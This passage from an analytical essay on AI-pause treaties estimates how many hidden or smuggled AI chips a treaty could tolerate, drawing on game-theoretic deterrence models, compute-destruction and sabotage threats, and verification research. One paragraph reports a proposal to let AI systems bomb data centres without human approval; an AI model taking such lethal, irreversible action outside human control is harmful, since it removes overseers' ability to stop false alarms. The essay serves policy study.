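So far, a defector has counted as ahead once its AI surpassed the best lawful AI. By that definition, a party level with the frontier needs only one secret improvement to get ahead, even one too small to be useful. Gan therefore considers another definition for equal countries, in which a breakout is decisive only once the defector has made as much progress as a full-speed programme would in its first 12 months. A country that secretly restarted its whole programme would need 12 months to make that much progress if it restarted at the beginning of the pause, seven if it waited a year, and just under four if it waited two.

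A covert project with a small, fixed stock would take far longer. By the square-root rule, it would need about half the compute the leader was using for research when the pause began to gain such a lead within 24 months. The amount of hidden compute that can be tolerated from a party level with the frontier is therefore zero if overtaking means being slightly ahead, but very large if it means being far ahead. With a stolen model and 300,000 chips, a defector would overtake the frontier immediately under the first definition, but might never do so in a way that mattered under the second.

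Gan adds the same kind of caveat to his main example, in which the follower cheats from the start of a 36-month pause and the leader waits until the end. The follower overtakes the frozen frontier after 12 months and has the world's best AI for the next two years, but it still doesn't reach the final milestone first. In his model, that milestone is AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to copy, and its own research is only about 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same level. The leader restarts with 64 times the compute it had when it stopped and reaches the milestone less than four months later.

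Gan's 12-month deadline is therefore right only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use its better AI to attack or coerce the leader before the leader restarts. Gan notes that if all that matters is who reaches the final milestone first, the follower's cheating would not be decisive in his calibration, even though the follower used its whole programme rather than just a few missing chips. That conclusion assumes the leader can switch its data centres back to research, but the follower might disable them during the two years it is ahead.

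## How reliance on deterrence changes the answer

The parties to an agreement can set their tolerance for missing chips with the aim of deterring cheating or of making sure that it fails. Ticket inspectors on trains rely on deterrence. They miss most fare-dodgers, but the fine is high enough that few passengers take the risk. Airport security staff need to find nearly every bomb, because one that gets through is a disaster however many attackers the searches deter.

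Deterrence fits the relative measure because a government weighing the gains from cheating against the risks will ask whether its hidden chips could put it ahead of the treaty's frontier. It may decide not to cheat if they probably couldn't. Someone who thinks a single covert superintelligence would kill everyone needs something closer to airport security, which aims to stop every attempt.

### What it costs to deter a government

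Gan assigns a value to both aims, using a game between two governments that have agreed to pause AI development. Each can keep to the pause or secretly advance. The table shows one government's payoffs.

| | The other government pauses | The other government advances |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | cooperation: 2.5 | waiting while the rival advances: 0.6 |
| It advances | breakout: 3.2 | race: 1.0 |

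Gan builds the four payoffs from smaller assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and sole control of advanced AI is worth another 4, which the countries split evenly if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A country that breaks out therefore has an 80% chance of getting 5, minus 0.8, for an expected payoff of 3.2. Gan says that there is no evidence to guide the values of survival and control, and his other inputs are illustrative too.

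Without inspections, each government does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore advance, and each gets a payoff of 1.0, less than the 2.5 each would get if both paused.

Inspections help by giving the other government a chance to respond. Gan assumes that inspectors would discover a breakout at an average rate of m findings a month. A finding is useful only within the response window, w, which is the cheat's catch-up time minus the time the other government needs to restart its own programme. If the finding comes in time, the other government restarts and the cheat gets only the race payoff. Otherwise the cheat gets the breakout payoff. The chance of a timely finding is 1 − e^(−mw), so complying is at least as good as cheating when:

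m ≥ ξ ÷ w

ξ = ln[(breakout − race) ÷ (cooperation − race)]

The quantity ξ measures how tempting a breakout is. In the example it is ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383, and deterrence requires about a 32% chance of timely detection. A cheat would then get 1.0 about 32% of the time and 3.2 the other 68%, for an average of 2.5, the same as it gets by complying. With a 12-month window, inspectors need only 0.032 findings a month. At that rate they would take 31 months on average to discover a breakout, so they would usually be too late.

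### What it costs to stop one

A government that cheats despite those odds succeeds 68% of the time. To hold its chance of success down to some level β, inspectors need a higher rate:

m ≥ ln(1/β) ÷ w

For a 5% chance of success and a 12-month window, this is about 0.25 findings a month, nearly eight times the rate that deters.

The governments in Gan's model would reject monitoring at 0.25 findings a month. Monitoring at a rate of m costs each government 27 × m, and cooperation is worth only 1.5 more to each than racing, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 findings a month. At 0.25, monitoring would cost each government more than four times what it gains from the agreement. Even at the highest rate they would accept, a breakout with a 12-month window would still succeed 51% of the time.

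A high success rate matters less if deterrence prevents attempts. If 68% of attempts would succeed, however, the chance of an attempt must stay below about 7% to keep the overall chance of a successful breakout below 5%. The parties would have to be very sure of each other's motives. At the deterrence threshold, a government is indifferent between complying and cheating. If it secretly valued a breakout at 4.0 instead of 3.2, deterring it would take a 50% chance of detection.

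Gan doesn't convert these rates into hidden chips, but we can do so roughly by extending his simple catch-up formula, as before, to a covert project that has only part of the follower's compute. The table below assumes that the follower's whole programme uses ten million H100-equivalents and that inspectors work at 0.056 findings a month, the highest rate that both governments would pay for.

| Chance of success the parties accept | Response window needed | Largest hidden stock that leaves such a window |
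|---|---|---|
| 68%, enough to deter | 6.9 months | more than the whole programme |
| 51% | 12 months | about 10 million |
| 25% | 25 months | about 220,000 |
| 10% | 41 months | about 2,600 |
| 5% | 54 months | about 100 |

On these assumptions, a government that relied on deterrence could ignore any plausible number of missing chips, while one that wanted to stop 95% of breakouts could tolerate about a hundred. That range is wider than the thousandfold difference between the strictest and loosest proposals for a training ban.

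The lower rows are unreliable because the catch-up formula is too strict for very small stocks. A hundred chips would take well over a century to perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But the table is too optimistic in assuming that inspectors would find a small project as easily as a large one. The ratio between the windows is more reliable than the chip counts. With Gan's payoffs, a 5% limit on success requires a window nearly eight times as long as deterrence does, whatever inspections cost.

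### How long deterrence lasts

The same two limits give a shortest workable response window of about 6.9 months (0.383 ÷ 0.056), which Gan calls the critical window. With a shorter window, deterring a breakout costs more than the governments are willing to pay.

A follower that restarted its whole programme at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to catch up, well above the limit. Its catch-up time shrinks as its declared compute grows, and in the example it falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9 of the pause. Cooperation lasts only until month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. Cooperation also lasts longer, until month 25.5, if both governments do the same safety research and can verify this, because the pause is then worth more to them.

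How long the agreement lasts depends mainly on declared chips. A hidden stock of fixed size does not become more dangerous while the frontier is frozen, so a stricter limit on missing chips would do little to make the agreement last longer.

If the slightest lead is decisive, no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout between equally capable countries. Gan finds that such countries can cooperate only if the lead a cheat would need, measured in months of full-speed progress, is at least as long as the critical window. Cooperation is possible until month 12.4 of the pause if the decisive lead is 12 months, but is never possible if it is six months.

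### Threatening to restart the race

In Gan's game, the penalty for cheating is that the other government starts racing again. An advantage of this threat is that the government making it doesn't need to know where the hidden chips are. But it does need enough chips of its own and good evidence that the other side is cheating. A shortfall in the chip count would be weak evidence by itself, since some chips will have been scrapped or lost. Gan avoids this difficulty by assuming that every finding is true and public.

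The threat is credible only if racing would be better than waiting while the rival advances. In the main example, racing is better, at 1.0 against 0.6. But Gan also tries the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would rather wait than restart, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. The agreement is then workable only until month 10.4.

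If a race is much safer, with a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat to restart it is credible from the first day. But the governments gain so little from pausing that, at the original monitoring cost, cooperation is workable only until month 0.1. Deterrence by restarting therefore works only if governments fear AI enough to pause, but not so much that they would refuse to race. People who agree with MIRI that anyone's superintelligence endangers everyone would be threatening to restart the race they most want to prevent.

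Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's critique of Plan A, argues that a restarted race could also be worse than the one the plan interrupted. The declared chips would speed up an intelligence explosion. Unused software would also pile up, because companies would have to publish new algorithms and the consortium running the agreement would then ban the dangerous ones. A defector could adopt every banned technique almost at once. More countries and companies would be able to start a fast explosion, and a government that thought a rival could reach superintelligence within a week would be tempted to go first.

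One reader of Forethought's post objected that some experiments take a week however many chips are available, so developers could not make a year of progress in a day. That is a good reason to doubt the most extreme figure, but even an explosion lasting a few months would be too fast for inspectors who need 31 months on average to find a breakout.

How much the build-up of compute adds to the danger depends on how dangerous AI would have been without it. Forethought points out that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to cause extinction, making it a hundred times faster can't make matters much worse. But if the risk would otherwise be 10%, because a shortage of compute would have prevented any explosion, the build-up could create a new danger.

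### Mutually Assured Compute Destruction

The AI Futures Project's answer is to make each side's compute easy for the other to destroy. Davidson raised the problem when he read a draft of Plan A, and Forethought describes Mutually Assured Compute Destruction as central to the plan for this reason. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz also identifies it as the team's answer. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and American chips would stop working unless China kept sending them encrypted permission to continue. China would put its data centres in Canada, and the United States would have the same power over them. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, presents this as a way to keep progress reversible, because each side could destroy what the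 other had built since the deal.

A defector would not keep its hidden chips in Mongolia or Canada, and it would be unlikely to fit them with an off switch that its rival controls. Under Mutually Assured Compute Destruction, the rival could therefore punish the government behind a covert project without stopping the project. That threat may still deter a government that values its declared data centres more than its chance of a secret breakthrough.

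But carrying out the threat would make the hidden chips more important. According to Forethought, Plan A lets countries keep some compute in "cold storage", beyond their rivals' reach, with 80% belonging to the United States and 8% to China. Suppose the stored chips amounted to what the world had at the start of 2029, about 200 million H100-equivalents. If the two sides destroyed everything else in 2040, half a million hidden chips would rise from about 1/4,000,000 of the world's stock to about 1/400. They would still add only about 3% to the 16 million or so that China had in storage. But a tolerance for hidden chips based on the size of the lawful stock in 2040 could be much larger than half a million, and it would be far too high once most of that stock was destroyed.

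Forethought is most worried that the injured party wouldn't carry out its threat to destroy the cheater's data centres. In nuclear deterrence, the fear of retaliation stops each side from attacking. Here the same fear would stop China from destroying American data centres after the United States had cheated, because China would expect to lose its own. China would also fall further behind, going from roughly half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much. The United States might already have copied its best models somewhere safe.

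The threat has to cover chip factories and robots as well as data centres, or the defector could quickly rebuild. Forethought estimates that carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy, and doubts that governments would do this, given that Nvidia's lobbying was enough to get export controls on its chips removed. As one fix, it suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval once they detect a violation.

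Automatic retaliation would make the threat more believable and a false alarm more dangerous. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, warns that deliberately exposed data centres could tempt a government to strike first, or to use its own for a breakout before losing them. Nuclear forces that can survive an attack don't create the same pressure. A chip count that came up short could easily cause a false alarm. Governments would therefore want to see a large shortfall before imposing a very destructive penalty, but those that wanted to be sure of stopping a breakout would have to act on a small one.

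### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Sabotage is a threat against the covert project itself. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a situation they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that tries to dominate the others through AI must expect them to disable its project. Its rivals could start with cyberattacks and, if those failed, strike the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this could keep the peace between great powers, provided governments tell one another in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see what is happening inside them.

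A covert project breaks that last condition. Rivals can't aim a missile at a data centre without knowing where it is, and a cyberattack needs a way into the network, which a careful project would keep disconnected from the outside world. Spies might recruit an engineer or tamper with replacement parts without knowing where the chips were, but they would still need to know something about the project. Rivals could instead attack the defector's known data centres, but the hidden ones would keep running.

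MIRI's proposed agreement would include sabotage in a formal series of "protective actions", which could be used against countries inside or outside the treaty. Members would begin with sanctions, move on to cyberattacks, and then seize or disable the hardware, or in extreme cases destroy it. They would look for suspected projects by pooling intelligence, protecting whistleblowers and demanding inspections at 24 hours' notice.

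MIRI also describes how this could go wrong. A state that believed it could build superintelligence before anyone stopped it might "dash for the finish line". If other states had chips and weren't certain they could stop it, they might leave the agreement and race too. Failed sabotage would then restart the race the agreement was meant to prevent, with the hidden project already under way.

### Actors that threats do not reach

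Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend nonproliferation, rather than Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, to stop terrorists. This includes tracking advanced chips much as governments track the materials for nuclear and chemical weapons. A terrorist group has no data centres to lose, and it may not care whether an attack provokes retaliation. If an older model can help it make a biological weapon, it doesn't need to overtake the lawful frontier, so comparing its hidden compute with that frontier gives no useful threshold.

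A government may also be hard to deter because it doesn't believe its project is dangerous, though everyone else would share the consequences if it were wrong. Setting every chance of catastrophe in Gan's example to zero raises the cooperation payoff to 2.8, the breakout payoff to 4.2 and the race payoff to 2.2. Deterring a government with these beliefs would take a 70% chance of timely detection, rather than 32%. Under inspections designed for the original example, it would expect a payoff of about 3.6 from cheating, compared with 2.8 from cooperating. It would also pay for at most 0.022 findings a month, less than half as much as before.

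Companies can have a similar incentive. MIRI observes that firms outside the coalition could make huge profits if a risky project succeeded, but would not have to pay for the damage if a superintelligence killed everyone.

Threats are even less able to prevent accidents. A developer may think a training run is safe and find out too late that it isn't, without ever having decided to do what the threat is supposed to discourage. A covert project meant only to keep up with its rivals could have the same accident as one meant to dominate them.

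In all these cases, the harm depends on whether the project can produce a dangerous capability, not on whether it is ahead. The relative measure is of little use here, so the parties need some version of the absolute one.

The usual reply is that actors of this kind rarely have enough chips. MIRI explains that American companies design most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. Three companies dominate the market for the memory these chips need. If the United States, China and their close allies cooperated, an outsider would find it virtually impossible to make competitive chips, and the chips it already had would wear out.

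Prices support this reply if the danger threshold is high. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that price, the chips for a year-long training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $100 million, not counting buildings and electricity, and few terrorist groups have that much money. The chips for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $1 million. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the chips for the equivalent of the $100 million run would cost less than $4 million after three years. MIRI thinks research in countries outside the coalition could eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in compute, but expects this would take a state with few chips many years.

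The reply does not help against a thief who copies a finished model and needs only a few chips to run it. It is even weaker against a government that sincerely believes its project is safe, because a government could have hundreds of thousands of hidden chips. Inspectors who know only that 20,000 chips are missing can't tell whether a government has them all or they are scattered among owners who could do little with them.

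### When a government no longer wants the agreement

Friedman argues that monitoring may reveal a violation, but even perfect monitoring can't give either state a reason to keep accepting an agreement's terms as technology, leaders and relative power change. He thinks Plan A has this problem from the start. The plan would give China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which could make it unacceptable to Washington, but Beijing would see a deal that preserved America's lead as containment.

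Gan's game shows how sensitive an agreement could be to such changes. In the main example, each country expects half the control of advanced AI if they race. If the leader would get 55%, the follower has less to gain from the pause and is more tempted to break out, so cooperation ends at month 10.8 instead of month 18.9. At 60%, it ends at month 2.9. The hidden stock and the inspectors are the same in all three cases. A tolerance small enough to deter cheating when the parties signed could therefore fail to deter it after a change of government or a breakthrough in chipmaking.

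Friedman would start with narrower obligations and limited inspections, make concessions reversible, and require notice before withdrawal. MIRI's agreement gives a departing state 12 months to help neutralise its chip clusters and anything else that would help it build superintelligence, after which it may face protective actions. This requires cooperation from a government that has just rejected the agreement, and inspectors can neutralise only the chips they know about. A state with 100,000 hidden chips could give up everything it had declared and still have a head start in the next AI race.

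## How many chips could go uncounted, set against each measure

A hidden stock of 100,000 chips is well within the range of what may already be missing from the records. The tolerances discussed so far run from 16 chips to several hundred thousand, and a tolerance is usable only if inspectors have some hope of keeping the uncounted stock below it. Nobody has yet counted chips for a treaty, but researchers have estimated how many smugglers have moved, how many have no known owner, and how many a government could set aside before an agreement began.

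Some of these estimates count chips and others count H100-equivalents, which can give very different numbers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to satisfy American export rules. They amount to about 224,000 H100-equivalents. A B200, a newer chip, counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. A thousand missing chips could therefore be about 150 H100-equivalents if they are H20s, or 2,500 if they are B200s.

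### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its median estimate for the number of physical chips is 466,000. The smuggled compute would be about 3% of the world's total and a third of China's.

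Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimated this figure in two ways. It first added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two unproven cases account for nine-tenths of that total. It then scaled the total up to include undetected smuggling, assuming that between 10% and 80% of smuggling is detected. Its central guess of 25% draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second method multiplied the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year. The first method gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second gave 700,000. Averaging the two produced a narrower range than either method alone, and the vendor method's range went as high as 2.3 million.

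ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 193,500 to about 1.3 million. Its agreement with Epoch AI's estimate is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both build on work by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, which estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk counted each of those chips as an H100, whereas Epoch AI allows for older models and converts them to about 103,000 H100-equivalents. New evidence can also change the figures substantially. News of a single alleged smuggling plot raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

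Chips smuggled into China may not be hidden from its government. Selling them is legal there, and a government that meant to comply with a treaty could order their owners to register them. But the United States would have no reliable sales records to check China's declaration against.

The chips are also spread among many buyers. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough compute in one laboratory. If a single project collected all 660,000 H100-equivalents, it would have slightly more than the 615,000 that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

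### Chips without a known owner or address

Koopmanschap and Barten start from a world stock of 20.2 million chips, though that total matches Epoch AI's count of H100-equivalents. They report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China without naming companies, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these too, leaving about a million untraced.

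That million is a judgement, and it probably overlaps with the smuggled chips, so the two figures shouldn't be added together. It is also no larger than a past error in the ownership data, which inflated the stock held by unnamed owners by about a million H100-equivalents until April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026).

Inspectors can know who owns a chip without knowing which building it is in. Koopmanschap and Barten say that Epoch AI had located only 15% of the stock, a figure that appears in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 large American sites holding about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Most of the rest is probably in ordinary commercial data centres that nobody has mapped yet.

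Small sites are much harder to find than large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images reliably reveal data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100-equivalents. In one test, image-recognition software found every site above that size and missed every smaller one in the sample. Electricity records are also less useful for finding small sites, because there are far more candidates to check. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than a tenth of a megawatt, enough to power 100 H100-equivalents.

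Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can rule out, with full confidence, a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents that a government is trying to hide, although the larger would be difficult to conceal. They note that the 10,000 figure comes from a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Both figures are for individual sites, whereas a treaty's tolerance would apply to a country, which could have more than one hidden site. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one method among several.

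### Chips that a government could set aside

Plan A estimates how much compute China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, assuming China began a year before the agreement and both countries acted competently. The 80% range is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute. The median at publication was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If the world's stock were 200 million H100-equivalents, as in the scenario at the start of 2029, the range would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. None of these figures accounts for chips that inspectors might find later.

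According to *Introducing Plan A*, 1.5% of existing chips might escape the search, which is close to the top of that range. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. The smuggled stock is 3% of the world's compute, which already exceeds the range, but it would be only 0.3% of a stock of 200 million.

One reader calculated that the Chinese covert project, with half a million chips, would need about 14 years to reach superintelligence. The median is three times as many chips, or 1.5 million. By Gan's square-root rule, a project of that size would work about 1.7 times as fast and take about eight years, finishing in about 2038, two years before the lawful programme. This is a crude extrapolation from one reader's figure, but it suggests that a project of median size could be fast enough to matter, so Plan A depends on inspectors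 finding it.

### The estimates beside the tolerances

A relative tolerance of 3% requires an estimate of the national programme. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, including about a million that Chinese companies rent abroad. Three per cent of the central estimate is 84,000. The tolerance for the Plan A estimate is 750,000, assuming that China keeps about an eighth of a world stock of 200 million. The strict absolute tolerance is 32 H100-equivalents, which would reach the threshold of MIRI's training ban in a year. The middle absolute tolerance is 16,000, which could match a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time.

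| Uncounted compute | H100-equivalents | Against a tolerance of 32 | Against a tolerance of 16,000 | Against 3% of China's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled to China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) | 21,000 times | 41 times | 8 times |
| No traceable owner | about 1 million | 31,000 times | 63 times | 12 times |
| One hidden data centre | 10,000–100,000 | 300–3,000 times | 0.6–6 times | 0.1–1.2 times |
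| Diverted before Plan A begins | 1.5 million (200,000–2.8 million) | 47,000 times | 94 times | 2 times |
| **Could inspectors meet the tolerance?** | | not for chips already sold | only with better tools than Plan A expects | only with new tools |

No inspectorate could account for all but 32 of a large country's existing chips. Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases includes a student with six chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched public records and found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. If those were H100s, they alone would exceed the national allowance of 32.

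Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored building, however low the threshold, because so few companies can make the chips. An agreement could therefore apply a strict tolerance to chips made after it began and a looser one to those already in circulation, which would gradually wear out.

A tolerance of 16,000 chips is about 0.08% of today's world stock. Even at the most optimistic end of Plan A's range, 0.1%, about 20,000 chips would go uncounted, which is slightly too many. If today's largest runs are nearer the forecast 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the tolerance rises to about 130,000 chips, or 0.6% of the stock, and Plan A's methods might be good enough. The relative tolerance of 84,000 chips is about 0.4% of the stock, which is also within the range the team thinks it could achieve.

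Of the tolerances that follow from Gan's model, present records could meet only very loose ones. If governments could detect and stop a covert project within 12 months, they could tolerate uncounted chips roughly equal to the follower's entire programme, which is more than even 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents. But finding a covert project that quickly would be as difficult as counting the chips. In Gan's main example, the inspections that deter cheating take 31 months on average to discover it.

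The percentage is also imprecise, because estimates of China's share of compute vary. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Chinese companies just over 5% of the world total, excluding smuggled and rented chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives China 15% of the performance of AI supercomputers. CSIS counts 4.6 million Chinese chips and 14.3 million American ones without adjusting for speed, which makes China's share of the two countries' total 24%. A treaty that allowed each party 3% of its own compute would have to define which compute counts and how to measure it.

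### What Plan A's inspectors still lack

Friedman points out that, by Plan A's own assessment of verification, many essential systems don't exist yet. The plan's goal is declarations and new monitoring equipment for about 99% of the world's AI compute. Inspectors would have to look for missing chips and also confirm that chips in declared data centres were running existing models rather than secretly training new ones.

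One reader who worked through the proposed methods thought the goal should be to slow forbidden training on declared chips by a factor of 1,000. Going further would bring little benefit, because even in the plan's optimistic case 0.1% of the world's compute would be unmonitored, and that would become the larger danger. The same reasoning limits how strict the count of missing chips needs to be. Accounting for all but 32 chips, or about one in 630,000 of today's stock, would achieve little if declared data centres could secretly divert a thousandth of their capacity.

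One proposed safeguard, still in early testing, is to erase the memory of each rack of chips regularly so that no rack can store progress on a forbidden training run. A reader reported that in a first trial, proving that a rack was clean took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unerased. Someone who had worked on the plan replied that keeping storage drives outside the racks might cut the time to less than an hour.

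Another proposal uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that would let an operator prove what a chip had computed without revealing the model. In experiments with tiny models, producing the proof took over a million times as long as the computation. The operator could reduce this overhead by proving only a small random sample of the work, but specialists warned that longer texts would increase it further.

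Forethought doubts that verification could be highly reliable against a determined government, especially one that could use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses. It therefore suggests guardrails that would stop AI systems from helping with such searches. Rodriguez and Cox, who support the plan, are more confident. They estimate that the initial equipment would cost less than ten billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre, assuming engineers can make it work. If they are right, cost is a weaker excuse for a loose standard than it was for the IAEA.

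### Whether the standard should fit the instruments

With a tolerance of 32 chips, every large country would fail its first count, whether or not it was cheating. Inspectors would learn almost nothing from the failure, and governments would either ignore it or use it as a pretext against a rival they already distrusted. This is the best practical reason to choose a measure that inspectors can meet. One critic of MIRI's draft had a similar concern. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argues more broadly that technical and political barriers to verification limit what governments can agree to. He expects detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices to be especially difficult.

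Barnett objects that raising the tolerance doesn't make missing chips less dangerous. If 1,000 hidden chips could train a catastrophic model, a treaty that tolerated 84,000 would be easier to comply with but would not prevent the catastrophe. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that inspectors who can't find hidden data centres are monitoring only the chips that governments choose to show them.

The objection is right about the significant quantity, because how much compute is dangerous depends on what people can do with it. What inspectors can detect still matters, and should affect how the parties use the count and how much they trust it. If 32 chips are dangerous and inspectors can rule out only stocks above 100,000, the parties know that the count alone can't protect them and that they also need restrictions on research or ways to learn of a project from the people involved. Setting the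 significant quantity at 100,000 would hide the need for those other measures.

The relative measure isn't clearly easier to verify, either. It usually allows more missing chips, so the count is easier to pass. But to set that allowance, governments must estimate how large a rival's programme is, how far behind it is, how fast it learns from others and how soon they could stop it. A country has reason to mislead its rivals about most of these, and inspectors can't determine them by visiting data centres. An absolute limit also depends on an uncertain estimate, but everyone can make that estimate from the same published research.

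A standard based on what today's verification tools can detect could also soon be out of date. Using only public sources, Epoch AI has expanded its map of data centres from 15% of the world's compute to 44%. Harack argues that investing in verification now would give governments a wider range of possible agreements later.
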